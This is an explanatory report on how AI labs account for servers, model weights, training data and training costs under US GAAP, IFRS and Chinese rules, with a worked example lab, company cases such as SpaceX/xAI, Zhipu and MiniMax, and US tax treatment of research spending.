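Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that working old chips are not proof that the depreciation is right or that the investment is profitable. He notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to critics in November by saying that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Nadella's point supports a longer useful life but provides little evidence about returns.

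The test for writing down equipment would not settle the matter either. Under US rules, a company writes down servers only if the total cash it expects from using and eventually selling them, with no allowance for interest, is less than their recorded amount. On the six-year life, the example lab's servers are recorded at $933 million after Year 2. Suppose they would sell for $500 million. If managers expect $950 million of cash from them over the next four years, the lab records no loss. If they expect $900 million, it writes the servers down to $500 million and records a $433 million loss immediately.

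## Deciding whether model weights are an asset under US rules

The example lab can record its data licence and any servers it buys as assets because it acquired them from someone else. The model weights are a harder case because the lab made them itself. Whether they are an asset depends mainly on what the lab plans to do with them and on how uncertain the result still was when it spent the money.

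The FASB publishes its rules as one numbered collection, the Accounting Standards Codification. Topic 730 holds the 1974 rule on research and development, Subtopic 350-40 the rules for internal-use software, and Subtopic 985-20 the rules for external-use software. According to KPMG's *Software and website costs* (2026), AI gets no special treatment: once a company has worked out which rules apply, it accounts for a model like any other program. An accountant would first establish whether the lab built the weights or bought them, and then what they are for:

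| How the lab got the weights | Rules | When the lab can record an asset |
|---|---|---|
| Built for a research project | Topic 730 | Never |
| Built, and customers use them only as a hosted service | Subtopic 350-40 | Once management has committed the money and completion is probable |
| Built, and customers can get a copy | Subtopic 985-20 | Once the lab has shown that it can build the product to its design |
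| Bought as part of a business | Topic 805 | On purchase, at fair value |
| Bought separately | Depends on the use | On purchase, at cost, unless the weights are for research and have no alternative future use |

### Research, service or delivery

Labs train many models that no customer ever uses, some to test an idea and others to produce or grade data for a later model. If a lab builds a model for a particular research project, it expenses the whole cost, even if the model turns out to be useful elsewhere. KPMG gives the example of a company that needs software to analyse a compound for a possible drug. The company expenses the cost if it writes the program itself, but it can record an asset if it licenses the program from a supplier and the program has an alternative future use.

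Pilot projects also count as research. In another KPMG example, a bank tests a program at fewer than 1% of its branches and would need substantial further development to use it everywhere, so it expenses the trial. A lab that tests a new training method on a small model before scaling it up is in a similar position.

The accounting for a model that a lab sells to many customers depends on whether they can get a copy. A hosted service includes a software licence only if the customer has a contractual right to take the software at any time without significant penalty, and could feasibly run it on its own hardware or with another host. KPMG regards a cost above 10% of the total contract fees as a strong sign of a significant penalty. A right that arises only if the supplier breaks the contract is not enough. Chatbot subscribers and businesses whose software sends requests to a lab's servers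 normally get no right to the weights, so the model is internal-use software even if it has hundreds of millions of users.

If a lab sells hosted access to a model and also licenses copies of it, the external-use rules apply. A plan to license copies can be enough if the lab might realistically carry it out and has worked out details such as delivery, pricing and support. A survey of possible customers is not enough. If the lab adopts such a plan halfway through development, it must immediately expense any cost it capitalised earlier than the external-use rules allow. If it decides to license copies only after finishing the model, it subtracts the licence income, less direct selling costs, from the recorded cost of the weights and reports no profit on the licences until that cost reaches zero.

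Some labs let anyone download a model's weights for free. KPMG puts a free mobile game under the external-use rules because the developer licenses it to players and plans to earn money from it through advertising and in-game purchases. An open-weight model that a lab gives away to attract paying customers looks similar. The comparison is weaker if the lab doesn't plan to earn money from the model.

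The accounting for weights on a partner's cloud depends on the contract. If a lab rents servers from Amazon or Microsoft and runs its own service on them, it is a cloud customer, and the model remains internal-use software. But cloud companies also sell access to labs' models. If a cloud company runs the weights under a licence from the lab, the lab may have delivered software to a customer. KPMG makes this point about connecting software, which could fall under the external-use rules if its owner licenses it to the cloud provider. Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's technology, so those rules could apply even to models that most people use only through ChatGPT.

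### Starting and stopping for hosted models

The current rules for internal-use software date from 1998 and divide a project into three stages. A company expenses the cost of comparing options and deciding what to build, capitalises the cost of building and testing the software, and expenses the cost of running it once finished. Capitalising can begin only when the preliminary stage is over, authorised managers have committed the money, and the company will probably complete the software and use it as intended. It stops when all substantial testing is done and the software is ready for use.

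Qualifying direct costs include payments to outsiders for services used in the project and employees' pay for the time they spend on it. A company always expenses the cost of teaching people to use the software.

In September 2025 the FASB issued Accounting Standards Update (ASU) 2025-06, the first substantial change to these rules in more than 25 years. The update removes the stages, which suited projects that run in a fixed sequence better than the short, repeated cycles in which most teams now write software. The conditions about funding and probable completion remain. However, a company can no longer treat completion as probable while there is "significant development uncertainty". According to Deloitte's *FASB Amends Guidance on the Accounting for and Disclosure of Software Costs* (2025), either of two things creates such uncertainty:

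- The software has technological innovations, or novel, unique or unproven functions, and the company has not yet resolved the uncertainty about them through coding and testing.
- The company has not identified what the software most needs to do, or keeps making substantial changes to those requirements.

The Board expects companies to expense more of the cost of software they sell as a cloud service, because developing it can carry risks similar to those of developing software they deliver to customers.

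Companies must apply the update to financial years beginning after 15 December 2027 (from 1 January 2028 for calendar-year companies), but may adopt it earlier. If a company has a half-built project that no longer qualifies, one option is to remove the recorded cost from the balance sheet and deduct it directly from retained earnings, the running total of past profits. The cost then never reduces reported profit in any year.

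Deloitte gives the example of a company that adds an AI module to its accounting software. Management approves funding in January. By the end of June the company has decided what the module must do, but some of the functions are still unproven. By the end of September, coding and testing have shown that the module can do the job, although the model still needs training on enough data to perform well. Training ends in mid-December. In Deloitte's view, the company expenses its costs up to the end of September and capitalises eligible costs after that, including the cost of training the model. So training can produce an asset under the new rules if it takes place after the company has established that the software will work.

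### Technological feasibility for delivered models

If customers can get a copy of the model, the lab expenses everything until it establishes technological feasibility, which means it has done enough planning, design, coding and testing to show that it can produce the product to its specifications. A detailed program design is enough if the lab has also resolved any high-risk issues, such as unproven functions, through coding and testing. Otherwise the lab needs a "working model", which here means a version of the software that performs all the major planned functions and is ready for the first customers to test.

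From then until general release, the lab capitalises its production costs. That period may be especially short for AI. Crowe points out that a model's output varies, so a lab has to test it across the whole range of intended performance rather than rely on a demonstration under favourable conditions.

The two sets of software rules will be closer once the update takes effect, since both will require a company to resolve doubts about novel functions through coding and testing. They will still differ on indirect costs, and a lab with a hosted model can apply the test to a whole project and doesn't need a detailed design.

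### The example lab's weights

At most $490 million of the example lab's $1,000 million of spending in Year 1 could become the recorded cost of the weights: $400 million of compute for the final run, $40 million of pay for the people who worked on it, and $50 million of safety testing before release. The other $120 million of pay and the $300 million of exploratory compute are research. The data licence is a separate asset.

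The amount depends on whether the lab used dedicated compute for the final run and on when it resolved the uncertainty:

| Circumstances of the hosted model | Weights on the balance sheet at the end of Year 1 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty resolved before the final run, dedicated compute | 490 |
| Uncertainty resolved before the final run, shared compute | 90 |
| Uncertainty resolved when the final run ends | 50 |
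| Uncertainty resolved only by the testing | 0 |

The line between dedicated and shared compute is less firm than KPMG's treatment of cloud fees suggests. Crowe would let a company capitalise cloud compute for a production run if usage logs support the amount, and would otherwise expense all of it. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* deals with AI coding tools, but its reasoning would also apply to chips. If a company pays for each unit it uses, the usage records measure a direct cost. If it pays a fixed minimum regardless of use, dividing that sum among projects only allocates an overhead. Labs buy much of their compute under long commitments, so the form of its contract could prevent a lab from capitalising the compute even if it knew exactly how many chip-hours the run took.

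In the best case, the lab charges $245 million of the $490 million against profit in each of Years 2 and 3:

| Profit or loss ($ million) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights expensed | −940 | 570 | 570 | 200 |
| Weights recorded at 490 | −450 | 325 | 325 | 200 |

### Why frontier labs can arrive at nothing

The company in Deloitte's example had proved that its module worked before it fully trained the model. A frontier lab, one that builds the most capable models, often cannot separate the final training run from the test of whether the model works, because it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on the run partly to find out what a larger or differently trained model can do. By the time it knows, it has spent most of the money, and only testing remains.

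The lab would also struggle to meet the condition about performance requirements. Unlike a payroll program, which has a list of tasks to perform, a general-purpose model has a set of abilities the lab hopes for, and the lab often revises its targets after seeing early results or a competitor's release.

SpaceX has owned the Grok models since it took over xAI in February 2026, and its accounts fit this pattern. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its filing to sell shares to the public, SpaceX reports that technological feasibility typically comes shortly before general release. It expensed all its software development costs in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

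There is a reasonable argument for capitalising the cost of a final training run. Smaller experiments beforehand often let researchers forecast how accurately a larger model will predict text. If those experiments settle the method and the lab writes down in advance what the model must achieve, the final run begins to look like carrying out a known plan. That is close to Crowe's test for separating research from development work that a company can capitalise. But customers pay for abilities such as writing reliable code, which are harder to forecast than the accuracy of text prediction.

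Kruger (2026), in *Accounting for AI Development Costs Under US GAAP*, goes further. He treats training as a kind of coding and would capitalise training, validation and optimisation costs during the development phase. His reason is that language models learn from large collections of code and can write code themselves, but we can infer little about the cost of making models from what they can do. A better reason would be that training, like coding, turns a design into a working program. Even so, Kruger expects AI projects to incur a larger share of their costs in the preliminary stage than other software projects do, and companies must expense costs at that stage.

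His approach is easier to justify under the current rules than it will be under ASU 2025-06. Under the current wording, a lab could argue that it had finished the preliminary stage when it approved the final run, and that completion was probable because it had completed similar runs before. The best candidate for an asset under either version is probably a smaller variant of a released model, made by a proven method to a fixed specification. That variant is also likely to be one of the cheaper models the lab makes.

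A lab might also try dividing its work into several projects. In Deloitte's example, the module has one function based on existing technology and another that is new, and Deloitte accepts treating them as one project or two. If the company treats them as two, it starts capitalising the first function's costs in January. A lab could separate its billing system or user interface from the model, but it would have trouble dividing the weights, because the same numbers produce all the model's abilities.

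### Fine-tuning and retraining

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to suit it to particular tasks. A company that downloads an open-weight model for free has no purchase cost to record, but its fine-tuning costs can qualify as internal-use software. In Crowe's view, the company can generally begin capitalising these costs once it has chosen the base model, method and dataset, and management has committed to the project. Trial runs to test whether the approach works are research. Later runs that refine performance within the chosen approach may qualify, but a change to the basic technique may return the project to the preliminary stage.

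Oddly, a company that spends $2 million adapting an open model to sort its invoices may have an asset, while the lab that spent $500 million on the original may have none. This is because the rules depend on how predictable the work is, not on how much the model is worth.

KPMG's test for new training data also applies to retraining after release. The lab expenses retraining that maintains the model and treats retraining that adds a new ability as a new project. Crowe would also treat a change to the model's architecture, or its adaptation to a new use, as a new project.

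The new project has to pass the uncertainty test itself, although earlier work can make this easier. In a follow-up to Deloitte's example, the company extends its accounting module to a second kind of analysis. The function is new, but the company has already built something similar and needs only routine coding, testing and training. In Deloitte's view, the company can capitalise costs from the day management approves the work.

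For a lab, the boundary is unclear. Suppose the example lab retrains its model in Year 2, and the new version answers recent questions, makes fewer mistakes and can operate a web browser for the first time. Only the ability to use a browser adds a function. If one training run produced all three changes, the lab would need a supportable way to divide the cost. Without one, it would probably expense the whole run.

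### How long weights last

The yearly amortization charge for a hosted model starts when the model is ready for use and is usually the same each year. KPMG says the company should generally reconsider the useful life at least once every reporting period. A model's useful life is hard to estimate because it depends on when the lab will release a better one, which the lab may not know.

As with servers, a wrong estimate of useful life moves profit from one year to another. If the example lab had assumed a life of four years for its $490 million of weights, then decided at the start of Year 3 to withdraw the model at the end of that year, it would report a profit of $447.5 million in Year 2 and $202.5 million in Year 3, even though sales were the same in both years.

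The rules for delivered models limit this effect. Each year the company charges either an equal share of the remaining cost or a share in proportion to revenue, whichever is greater. Suppose the example lab delivered its model to customers, recorded $490 million, and expected revenue of $1,400 million in Year 2 and $600 million in Year 3. Year 2 would bring 70% of that revenue, so the lab would charge $343 million that year instead of the equal share of $245 million.

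For delivered software, the yearly charge appears in cost of revenue, so capitalising moves development costs there from research and development. If the example lab delivered its model, earned revenue of $1,000 million a year and spread the $490 million evenly over two years, its gross margin in Year 2 would fall from 60% to 35.5%. A lab with the same development costs that expensed the weights would report the 60% margin.

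### Impairment, and the model nobody wants

If a hosted model loses value faster than the lab expected, the lab applies the same impairment test as for servers, comparing the recorded amount with the total cash it expects to receive. The lab runs the test on the smallest group of assets whose cash flows are largely independent of those of other assets. If a single subscription covers all the lab's models, no model has separate cash flows, so the lab has to test them together.

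Suppose the lab capitalised the weights and at the end of Year 2 releases a successor, which it records at $600 million. The old model is still recorded at $245 million, but the lab now expects it to bring in only $100 million, and expects $2,000 million from the successor. If the lab tests the old model alone, the model fails because its expected cash is less than its recorded amount, and if it would sell for $90 million, the lab records a loss of $155 million. If the lab tests the two models together, it records no loss, because their expected cash of $2,100 million exceeds their recorded amount of $845 million.

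A lab that charges a separate price for each model would have a weaker case for grouping them. Grouping also cannot delay the loss for long. If the lab decides to withdraw the old model early, it must shorten the model's useful life and expense the remaining cost sooner. Once it stops using the model, it must write off whatever is left. If a lab no longer expects to finish a model, it may have to write that model down even when the rest of the group is healthy.

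The rules for delivered models are stricter. At each reporting date, a company compares each product's recorded cost with its net realisable value, which is roughly the product's expected revenue minus the costs of finishing and selling it. If the old model had been a delivered product with a net realisable value of $100 million, the lab would have had to record a loss of $145 million, however well the successor sold.

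### Buying weights with a business

A company that buys another business records the assets it acquires at fair value, the price it would get for each in an ordinary sale. These include unfinished research that the seller had already expensed. Goodwill is the amount the buyer pays beyond the value of the identifiable assets minus the liabilities it takes on. Listed companies test goodwill for impairment at least once a year instead of amortising it.

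Suppose a larger company buys the example lab at the end of Year 1 for $3,000 million. Valuers put the weights at $800 million and the data licence at its recorded $60 million, and the lab has no other assets or debts. The buyer records the remaining $2,140 million as goodwill. It then amortises the weights at $400 million a year in Years 2 and 3, so the model's profit in Year 2 is $170 million. If the lab had stayed independent and expensed its weights, it would have reported a profit of $570 million from the same model and customers.

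Microsoft bought Nuance, which made speech recognition software, for about $18.8 billion in 2022. In its accounts for that financial year, it allocated about $1.5 billion (about 8% of the price) to technology with an average life of five years, $2.6 billion to customer relationships and $16.3 billion to goodwill. These add up to more than the price because Microsoft also took on about $2 billion of liabilities. Microsoft did not give a separate figure for Nuance's models, and the deal predates the boom in generative AI, so it is a rough guide at best to what a buyer would allocate to a frontier model.

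### Buying weights without a business

A company that buys or licenses weights separately records no goodwill, and the accounting depends on how it plans to use them. If it plans to run them as internal-use software, it records the licence as an intangible asset, along with a liability for any fixed fees it still owes. The asset's useful life cannot exceed the licence term. If it buys them for research and they have no alternative future use, it expenses the price immediately. If it plans to build them into a product for customers, it can capitalise the full cost only if it has already established the product's technological feasibility. Otherwise, it can capitalise only the amount it could recover from an alternative future use.

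The difference between buying a business and buying assets matters for deals in which a large company licenses a lab's technology and hires most of its staff without buying the company. Such deals became common in 2024. In March of that year, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the founders of the AI company Inflection, along with most of its employees. Microsoft did not announce the price, but according to press reports it paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models.

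Even if the deal is called a licence, the accounting depends on whether the buyer has in substance acquired a business. Under US GAAP, a business needs inputs, such as technology, and a process that can help turn them into products or services. An organised group of skilled employees can provide that process. If the buyer has acquired a business, it records the licence at fair value and most of the rest, including the value of the team, as goodwill. If it has acquired only a group of assets, it divides the price among them, and the team can be one of those assets. It then expenses any part of the price that relates to unfinished research with no alternative future use. Two companies could therefore each pay $650 million for similar deals, and one could record almost all of it as assets while the other charged much of it against profit in the first year.

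The UK's competition regulator decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection was a merger under UK law, though it cleared the deal. That decision does not bind accountants, but the regulator, like them, was considering whether a team and its know-how together made up a business.

### SpaceX and xAI

When SpaceX took over xAI, it combined the two companies' accounts at their historical carrying amounts and recorded no new goodwill or other intangible assets. Elon Musk controlled both companies, and US GAAP treats a merger between companies under common control as a reorganisation of one owner's holdings. Unlike an ordinary purchase, the takeover therefore did not put the Grok models on the balance sheet at fair value. SpaceX accounted for xAI's earlier merger with X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025 in the same way.

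The old carrying amount of Grok's development was apparently zero. xAI began operating in March 2023, and SpaceX's restated accounts, which include xAI, show that the combined company expensed all its software development costs from 2023 to 2025. SpaceX had $11.8 billion of goodwill and $1.5 billion of other intangible assets at the end of 2025, but neither merger created them. Some of the goodwill probably dates from Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022.

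An unrelated buyer of xAI would have had to value the Grok models and charge their value against profit over their useful lives. SpaceX avoids that charge, so its future profits will look higher than an outside buyer's would have with the same models.

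## Applying international and Chinese rules to weights and data

Under IFRS, a single standard, IAS 38, covers most intangible assets, including software, data and patents. It sets the same conditions for recording an asset for a hosted model, a downloadable one and a tool that the lab uses only in-house. A frontier lab will probably still record no asset, as under US GAAP, but for slightly different reasons.

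### Six conditions for an asset

The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004) splits a project into a research phase and a development phase. Research includes looking for new knowledge and comparing possible methods, and a company expenses all of it. Development includes building and testing the method it has chosen. A company must capitalise development costs if it can show that six conditions hold, and may not if any of them fails:

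| The company must show | Applied to a final training run |
|---|---|
| That completing the asset is technically feasible | Hard before the run ends, if the lab is partly running it to find out what the model can do |
| That it intends to complete the asset and use or sell it | Usually easy, given an approved budget and a release plan |
| That it is able to use or sell the asset | Usually easy, unless a lawsuit or a failed safety test might block the release |
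| How the asset will probably bring in future benefits, for instance by showing that a market exists | Easier if an earlier model already has paying customers, but a rival may release a better model first |
| That it has the technical, financial and other resources to finish | Depends on chips and cash; a loss-making lab may need evidence that investors or lenders will fund the run |
| That it can measure the cost reliably | Possible with usage logs and staff time records |

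If a company cannot tell where research ended and development began, it treats the whole project as research. A lab that keeps changing its method during the final training run in response to early results could easily fall under this rule.

The asset includes only costs incurred from the date the company meets all the conditions, and earlier costs remain expenses. In the standard's example, a company spends 1,000 on a new production process during a year and meets the conditions on 1 December. It records an asset of 100, the amount it spent in December, and the other 900 remains an expense.

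For the example lab, timing matters as much as it does under US rules. The lab records the weights at $490 million if it can show that it meets all six conditions before the final run, and at $50 million if it can show feasibility only when the run ends.

The future-benefits condition may be harder to meet than the feasibility condition. Smaller experiments may convince a lab that the run will work, but they cannot show that customers will pay enough for the result. IAS 38 also requires managers to give more weight to outside evidence, such as signed contracts, than to their own forecasts. Under the US rules for hosted software, the company must be likely to finish the software and use it as intended, but it does not have to prove that a market exists. A lab could therefore meet the US test but not the international one.

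### Where the two sets of rules give different answers

Under KPMG's reading of the US rules, a lab with a hosted model cannot add the depreciation of shared servers to the cost of the weights. IFRS allows this under IAS 16, the standard on property and equipment, which lets a company include depreciation of equipment used for development in the cost of the asset it develops. Suppose the example lab owns its servers, depreciates them over six years, and meets all six conditions before the final run. It can add the run's $133 million of depreciation to the pay and testing costs and record the weights at $223 million, compared with $90 million under the US rules. IAS 38 also counts the amortisation of licences used to create an asset, so the lab could probably add part of the $30 million it expenses for its data in Year 1.

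IAS 38 also lets companies capitalise some purchases that they would have to expense under US rules. Companies can assume that a separately purchased asset will probably bring benefits, because the price already reflects what the buyer expects. If a lab paid $90 million for a dataset to use in one research project, with no other use for it, it would record an asset and amortise it under IAS 38, but expense the whole price at once under the US research rule.

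IFRS is stricter about spending after release. Under IAS 38, companies would only rarely add later spending to the cost of an existing intangible asset, because most of it maintains the asset's current benefits. A lab that retrains a released model would therefore usually expense the cost, unless it could show that the new version was a separate asset.

A company that adapts another firm's model can record the cost as an asset only if it controls what the work produces. In 2021 the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which answers questions about how to apply the standards, considered customers who customise software that a supplier hosts. It concluded that they often have no asset, because the supplier controls the software, but may have one if the work produces separate code that they control. By the same reasoning, a company that pays to fine-tune a model on a lab's servers would probably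 expense the cost, while one that fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model could have an asset. US rules let customers capitalise some of the cost of setting up hosted software and spread it over the contract, as the IASB's *Project update and input on initial streams* (2025) notes.

### What companies told the IASB

The IASB is reviewing IAS 38, and its staff asked companies and accounting firms how they apply the standard to AI. *Other potential test cases* (2026), a staff paper for the Board's January meeting, reports that companies typically expense the cost of developing AI applications because they can show technical feasibility and probable benefits only late in a project, after spending most of the money.

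Most of the companies consulted build applications on other firms' models and said their AI spending was still too small to matter much in their accounts, so the finding is only indirect evidence about labs. But the same reasoning should apply more strongly to a frontier lab, because its models are less predictable than an application built on a proven model. A few companies were content to expense AI costs for now but might want to capitalise them as spending grows.

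They also disagreed about how an AI asset's value would change over time. Some expected short useful lives because developers update AI applications constantly. One member of a group of companies that advises the IASB said that AI may gain value. If a particular model did, amortizing it over a short life would charge too much against profit in the early years. But a model usually improves because the lab spends more on it, and IAS 38 would normally treat that spending as a new cost.

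IASB staff read the annual reports of 23 companies, most of which appeared to develop software in short, repeated cycles. Several described a general policy for assets they develop themselves, usually by referring to the six conditions, but none explained how it decided when development began in a project with such cycles.

### Whether "training activities" include training a model

IAS 38 requires companies to expense "expenditure on training activities" when they incur it, along with advertising, start-up and relocation costs. A few stakeholders consulted by IASB staff asked whether this rule applies to training an AI application.

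The ban was clearly written with staff in mind. IAS 38 says elsewhere that a company usually has too little control over the benefits of training its employees, and the Interpretations Committee relied on this point in 2020 when it considered a supplier that trained its employees to serve a particular customer. Employees can leave and take their skills with them, but a lab keeps the weights on its own servers, decides who may use them, and can license or sell them.

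The ban does not mention staff, whereas a separate paragraph on the cost of an asset refers to "expenditure on training staff to operate the asset". A strict reader could therefore conclude that the ban is not limited to staff training.

The narrow reading is more convincing because the list gives examples of spending that creates no asset a company can record. A training run that produces weights meeting the six conditions doesn't belong on the list. The lab controls the weights, which distinguishes them from the results of advertising and staff training. Those who raised the question pointed to the future benefits of model training, which is a weaker argument because advertising and staff training bring future benefits too.

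Under the wide reading, the example lab could record at most the $50 million of testing costs. For now the question has little practical effect, because labs seldom meet the six conditions in time, but it would become important if the IASB relaxed the conditions. The staff suggested addressing the question in a later, broader review of when companies should record intangible assets.

### What the asset is, and who controls it

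Accountants also have to decide what counts as one asset, which they call the unit of account. Accounting firms and companies asked the IASB staff whether an AI asset is the application, the data behind it, or both together, and whether it is the software or the process that generates the outputs.

Recording weights and data as one asset or two can change profit. Suppose the example lab records its weights and its data licence as separate assets, then withdraws the model at the end of Year 2. It writes off the remaining cost of the weights but keeps the $30 million of data on its balance sheet, because it can still use the data for later models. If it had recorded them as one asset, it would probably have had to write off both.

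Successive versions of a model raise the same problem. If each version is a separate asset, the lab can record a new version when it meets the conditions for recognition, but has to shorten the useful life of the old one. If the whole model family is one asset, retraining counts as later spending on that asset, which the lab can rarely capitalise.

Control is particularly hard to establish for data. Under IAS 38, a company controls an asset if it can obtain the asset's benefits and restrict others' access to them. Legal rights are the usual evidence of control, but the standard does not require them. A lab that scrapes public websites cannot stop others from scraping the same pages, so at most it controls its own cleaned and sorted collection. A lab that publishes a model's weights also gives up much of its power to restrict access, although its licence may reserve some commercial uses.

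Chinese stakeholders and a few European companies told IASB staff that it is sometimes unclear who holds the property rights in data. A technology firm that builds AI applications with its customers' data asked whether it or the customer controls the result. The staff thought many of these questions concern data ownership and privacy law, which are outside the IASB's remit.

### China's guidance on data

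China's finance ministry issued its Interim Provisions on accounting for data resources in August 2023, effective 1 January 2024. They explain how to apply existing Chinese accounting standards, which largely match IFRS, to data resources. A company records data as inventory if it holds the data to sell in the ordinary course of business, and as an intangible asset if it holds the data for its own use. Weights are not data resources under the provisions, so a Chinese lab would apply the general standard to them.

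For data a company makes itself, the Provisions repeat the split between research and development. The IASB staff's summary lists five conditions instead of six, because it has no separate condition about being able to use or sell the asset.

The cost of purchased data includes the price, taxes, and the work needed to make the data usable, such as cleaning, labelling and masking personal details. Crowe and Kruger would expense much of that work under US rules. Suppose $15 million of the example lab's researcher pay went to cleaning the licensed data. Under the Chinese rules, the data asset would be $105 million and the yearly charge $35 million. With the weights expensed, the Year 1 loss would be $930 million instead of $940 million, and profit in each later year would be $565 million instead of $570 million.

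Companies that record data as an intangible asset must also show how much of it they bought and how much they developed. They must disclose its cost, useful life, amortisation and any impairment, and how much of their spending on data research and development they capitalised and how much they expensed. They may choose to describe where the data came from, who owns it and how they use it. An AI lab that followed these rules would tell investors much more about its data than US labs do.

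*The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, contrasts the Provisions with IFRS. It says companies reporting under IFRS expense the cost of generating data internally. That overstates the difference, because IAS 38 also requires companies to capitalise development costs once they meet its conditions. The larger change in China is that the government has told companies how to record data and encouraged them to do it.

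### How many companies record data, and why

In 2024, the first year of the new rules, about 100 of China's 5,400 listed companies recorded data assets, according to studies that the IASB staff reviewed. The data made up 1–2% of their total assets on average, and the companies had generated most of it themselves. About a quarter of those that recorded data as an intangible asset later changed the amount. Such a high share suggests that companies were unsure what qualified, though the changes may have had ordinary causes.

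The first amounts were also small because companies could not include money they had spent on data before the rules took effect, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Listed Firms Include Data Assets in Financial Reports for First Time*.

Data assets grew quickly in 2025 but remained rare. In *134家企业入表38.6亿元 数据资产化驶入快车道*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Securities Times*, 郭 and 江 (2026) counted 134 listed companies with 3.86 billion yuan of data assets, 76% more than a year earlier. Only 22 million yuan of this was inventory. China's three big telecoms companies held about 42% of the total. The most relevant case for AI labs is iFlytek, a speech and language AI company, which recorded 315 million yuan. An academic quoted in the article attributes this mainly to data that iFlytek bought to train large models.

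By March 2026, 417 unlisted companies had recorded data as assets, and local governments owned more than 300 of those companies, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission says that companies have recorded data partly to make their finances look stronger. Local governments often borrow through companies they own, and Beijing has been pressing them to reduce that debt.

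Suppose such a company has debts of 800 million yuan and assets of 900 million, so its debts are 89% of its assets. If it capitalises 100 million yuan of data costs that it would otherwise have expensed, its assets rise to 1,000 million and the ratio falls to 80%, though it has no more cash. It cannot record the data at an appraiser's valuation, because the finance ministry and three other government bodies confirmed late in 2025 that cost is the only permitted basis. To inflate its assets, it would have to classify ordinary running costs as data development.

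Some companies have also borrowed against their data. *中国企业数据资产入表情况跟踪报告*, a survey by 屠, 李 and colleagues at the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance, found that unlisted companies had obtained 1.4 billion yuan of financing based on their data by March 2025. Others sold asset-backed securities, which are meant to repay investors from the income of a pool of assets. Sales had reached 20 billion yuan by May 2026, but most of the securities relied on income from sources other than data for repayment. In June 2026 China stopped approving new ones, partly because local governments' companies were using them to get around borrowing limits. People in the industry said the data was unlikely to generate much cash.

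Chinese law gives companies rights to hold data, use it and manage products made from it, but still no clear ownership. In July 2026 China's National Data Administration published trial guidelines for registering those rights. According to 郭 and 江, an earlier draft made registration a precondition for treating data as controlled. A register could settle some of the disputes about control that the IASB's staff regard as a matter for the law.

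### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their accounts are public. Hong Kong accepts accounts under IFRS, its own closely matching standards or, for mainland companies, Chinese standards. All three sets of standards contain a version of the six-condition test.

Both companies report heavy research and development expenses. The Zhipu figures below come from its prospectus, as relayed by Zhitong Finance's *Smart Spectrum Report* (2025), and the MiniMax figures from the news site Taibo:

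| | Revenue | Research and development expense | Expense as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2022 | 57.4 million yuan | 84.4 million yuan | 1.5 |
| Zhipu, 2023 | 124.5 million yuan | 528.9 million yuan | 4.2 |
| Zhipu, 2024 | 312.4 million yuan | 2,195.4 million yuan | 7.0 |
| MiniMax, 2024 | $30.5 million | $189 million | 6.2 |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $79.0 million | $253 million | 3.2 |

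In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent another 1,594.7 million yuan on research and development. It lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of $27.3 million, mainly because of development costs, especially computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Taibo attributes the rise in MiniMax's expense in 2025 to cloud services for training. Both companies therefore charge large training costs against profit as they incur them. MiniMax would find it hard to separate the cost of any one model anyway, since it says it continually upgrades its models and builds its products on them.

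MiniMax's total loss is a poor measure of what it spends on models. It lost 12.76 billion yuan in 2025, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026), but its adjusted loss was about $250 million, or roughly 1.7 billion yuan. Much of the difference comes from changes in the fair value of financial liabilities. At start-ups, these liabilities are usually preferred shares that early investors can ask the company to buy back. IFRS often treats such shares as debt, so when the company becomes more valuable, the debt grows and the increase counts as a loss. Investors' rising valuation of MiniMax, including its models, probably increased its reported loss, while the company recorded its spending on those models as an expense.

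Capitalising final training runs would not have made Zhipu or MiniMax profitable. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs used 12.3% of research compute at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax. If the same shares applied to all research and development spending, Zhipu could have capitalised about 196 million yuan in the first half of 2025, or 8% of its loss. MiniMax could have capitalised about $57 million in 2025, less than a quarter of its adjusted loss, and would have had to charge that amount against profit in later years.

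## Deducting training costs for tax

A lab's published accounts and its US tax accounts can treat the cost of a training run differently. In 2024, a typical lab deducted the whole cost from its reported profit at once, but tax law required it to treat most of the cost as an asset. Since 2025, a lab that met the accounting tests for recording its weights as an asset in its published accounts could still deduct the cost from its taxable income immediately.

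The federal tax rate on company profits is 21%, so a $100 deduction saves $21 if the company has income to offset.

### The rule of 2022 and its repeal

For decades, US companies could deduct research costs in the year they incurred them. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 ended this from 2022, requiring companies to spread domestic research costs over five years and foreign research costs over fifteen. The law counted all software development as research. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) reports that Congress included the change mainly to offset the cost of tax cuts in the same law, and that many companies expected Congress to repeal it before it took effect.

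In July 2025, Congress repealed the requirement that companies spread deductions for domestic research costs over several years. Section 174A of the tax code now lets companies deduct these costs immediately for tax years beginning after 31 December 2024. They can still choose to spread them over five years or more, according to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Rev. Proc. 2025-28* (2025). Foreign research costs must still be spread over fifteen years.

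The example lab's research costs in Year 1 are $910 million, which is everything except the data licence. When a company has to spread research costs, the period starts halfway through the tax year, so the first year gets only half a normal share:

| Deduction for the $910 million ($ million) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic research, current rule | 910 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
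| Domestic research, 2022–24 rule | 91 | 182 | 182 | 455 |
| Foreign research, either rule | 30 | 61 | 61 | 758 |

A company cannot speed up these deductions by abandoning the project. If it did the research abroad and scrapped the model after a year, it would still take its last deduction in Year 16.

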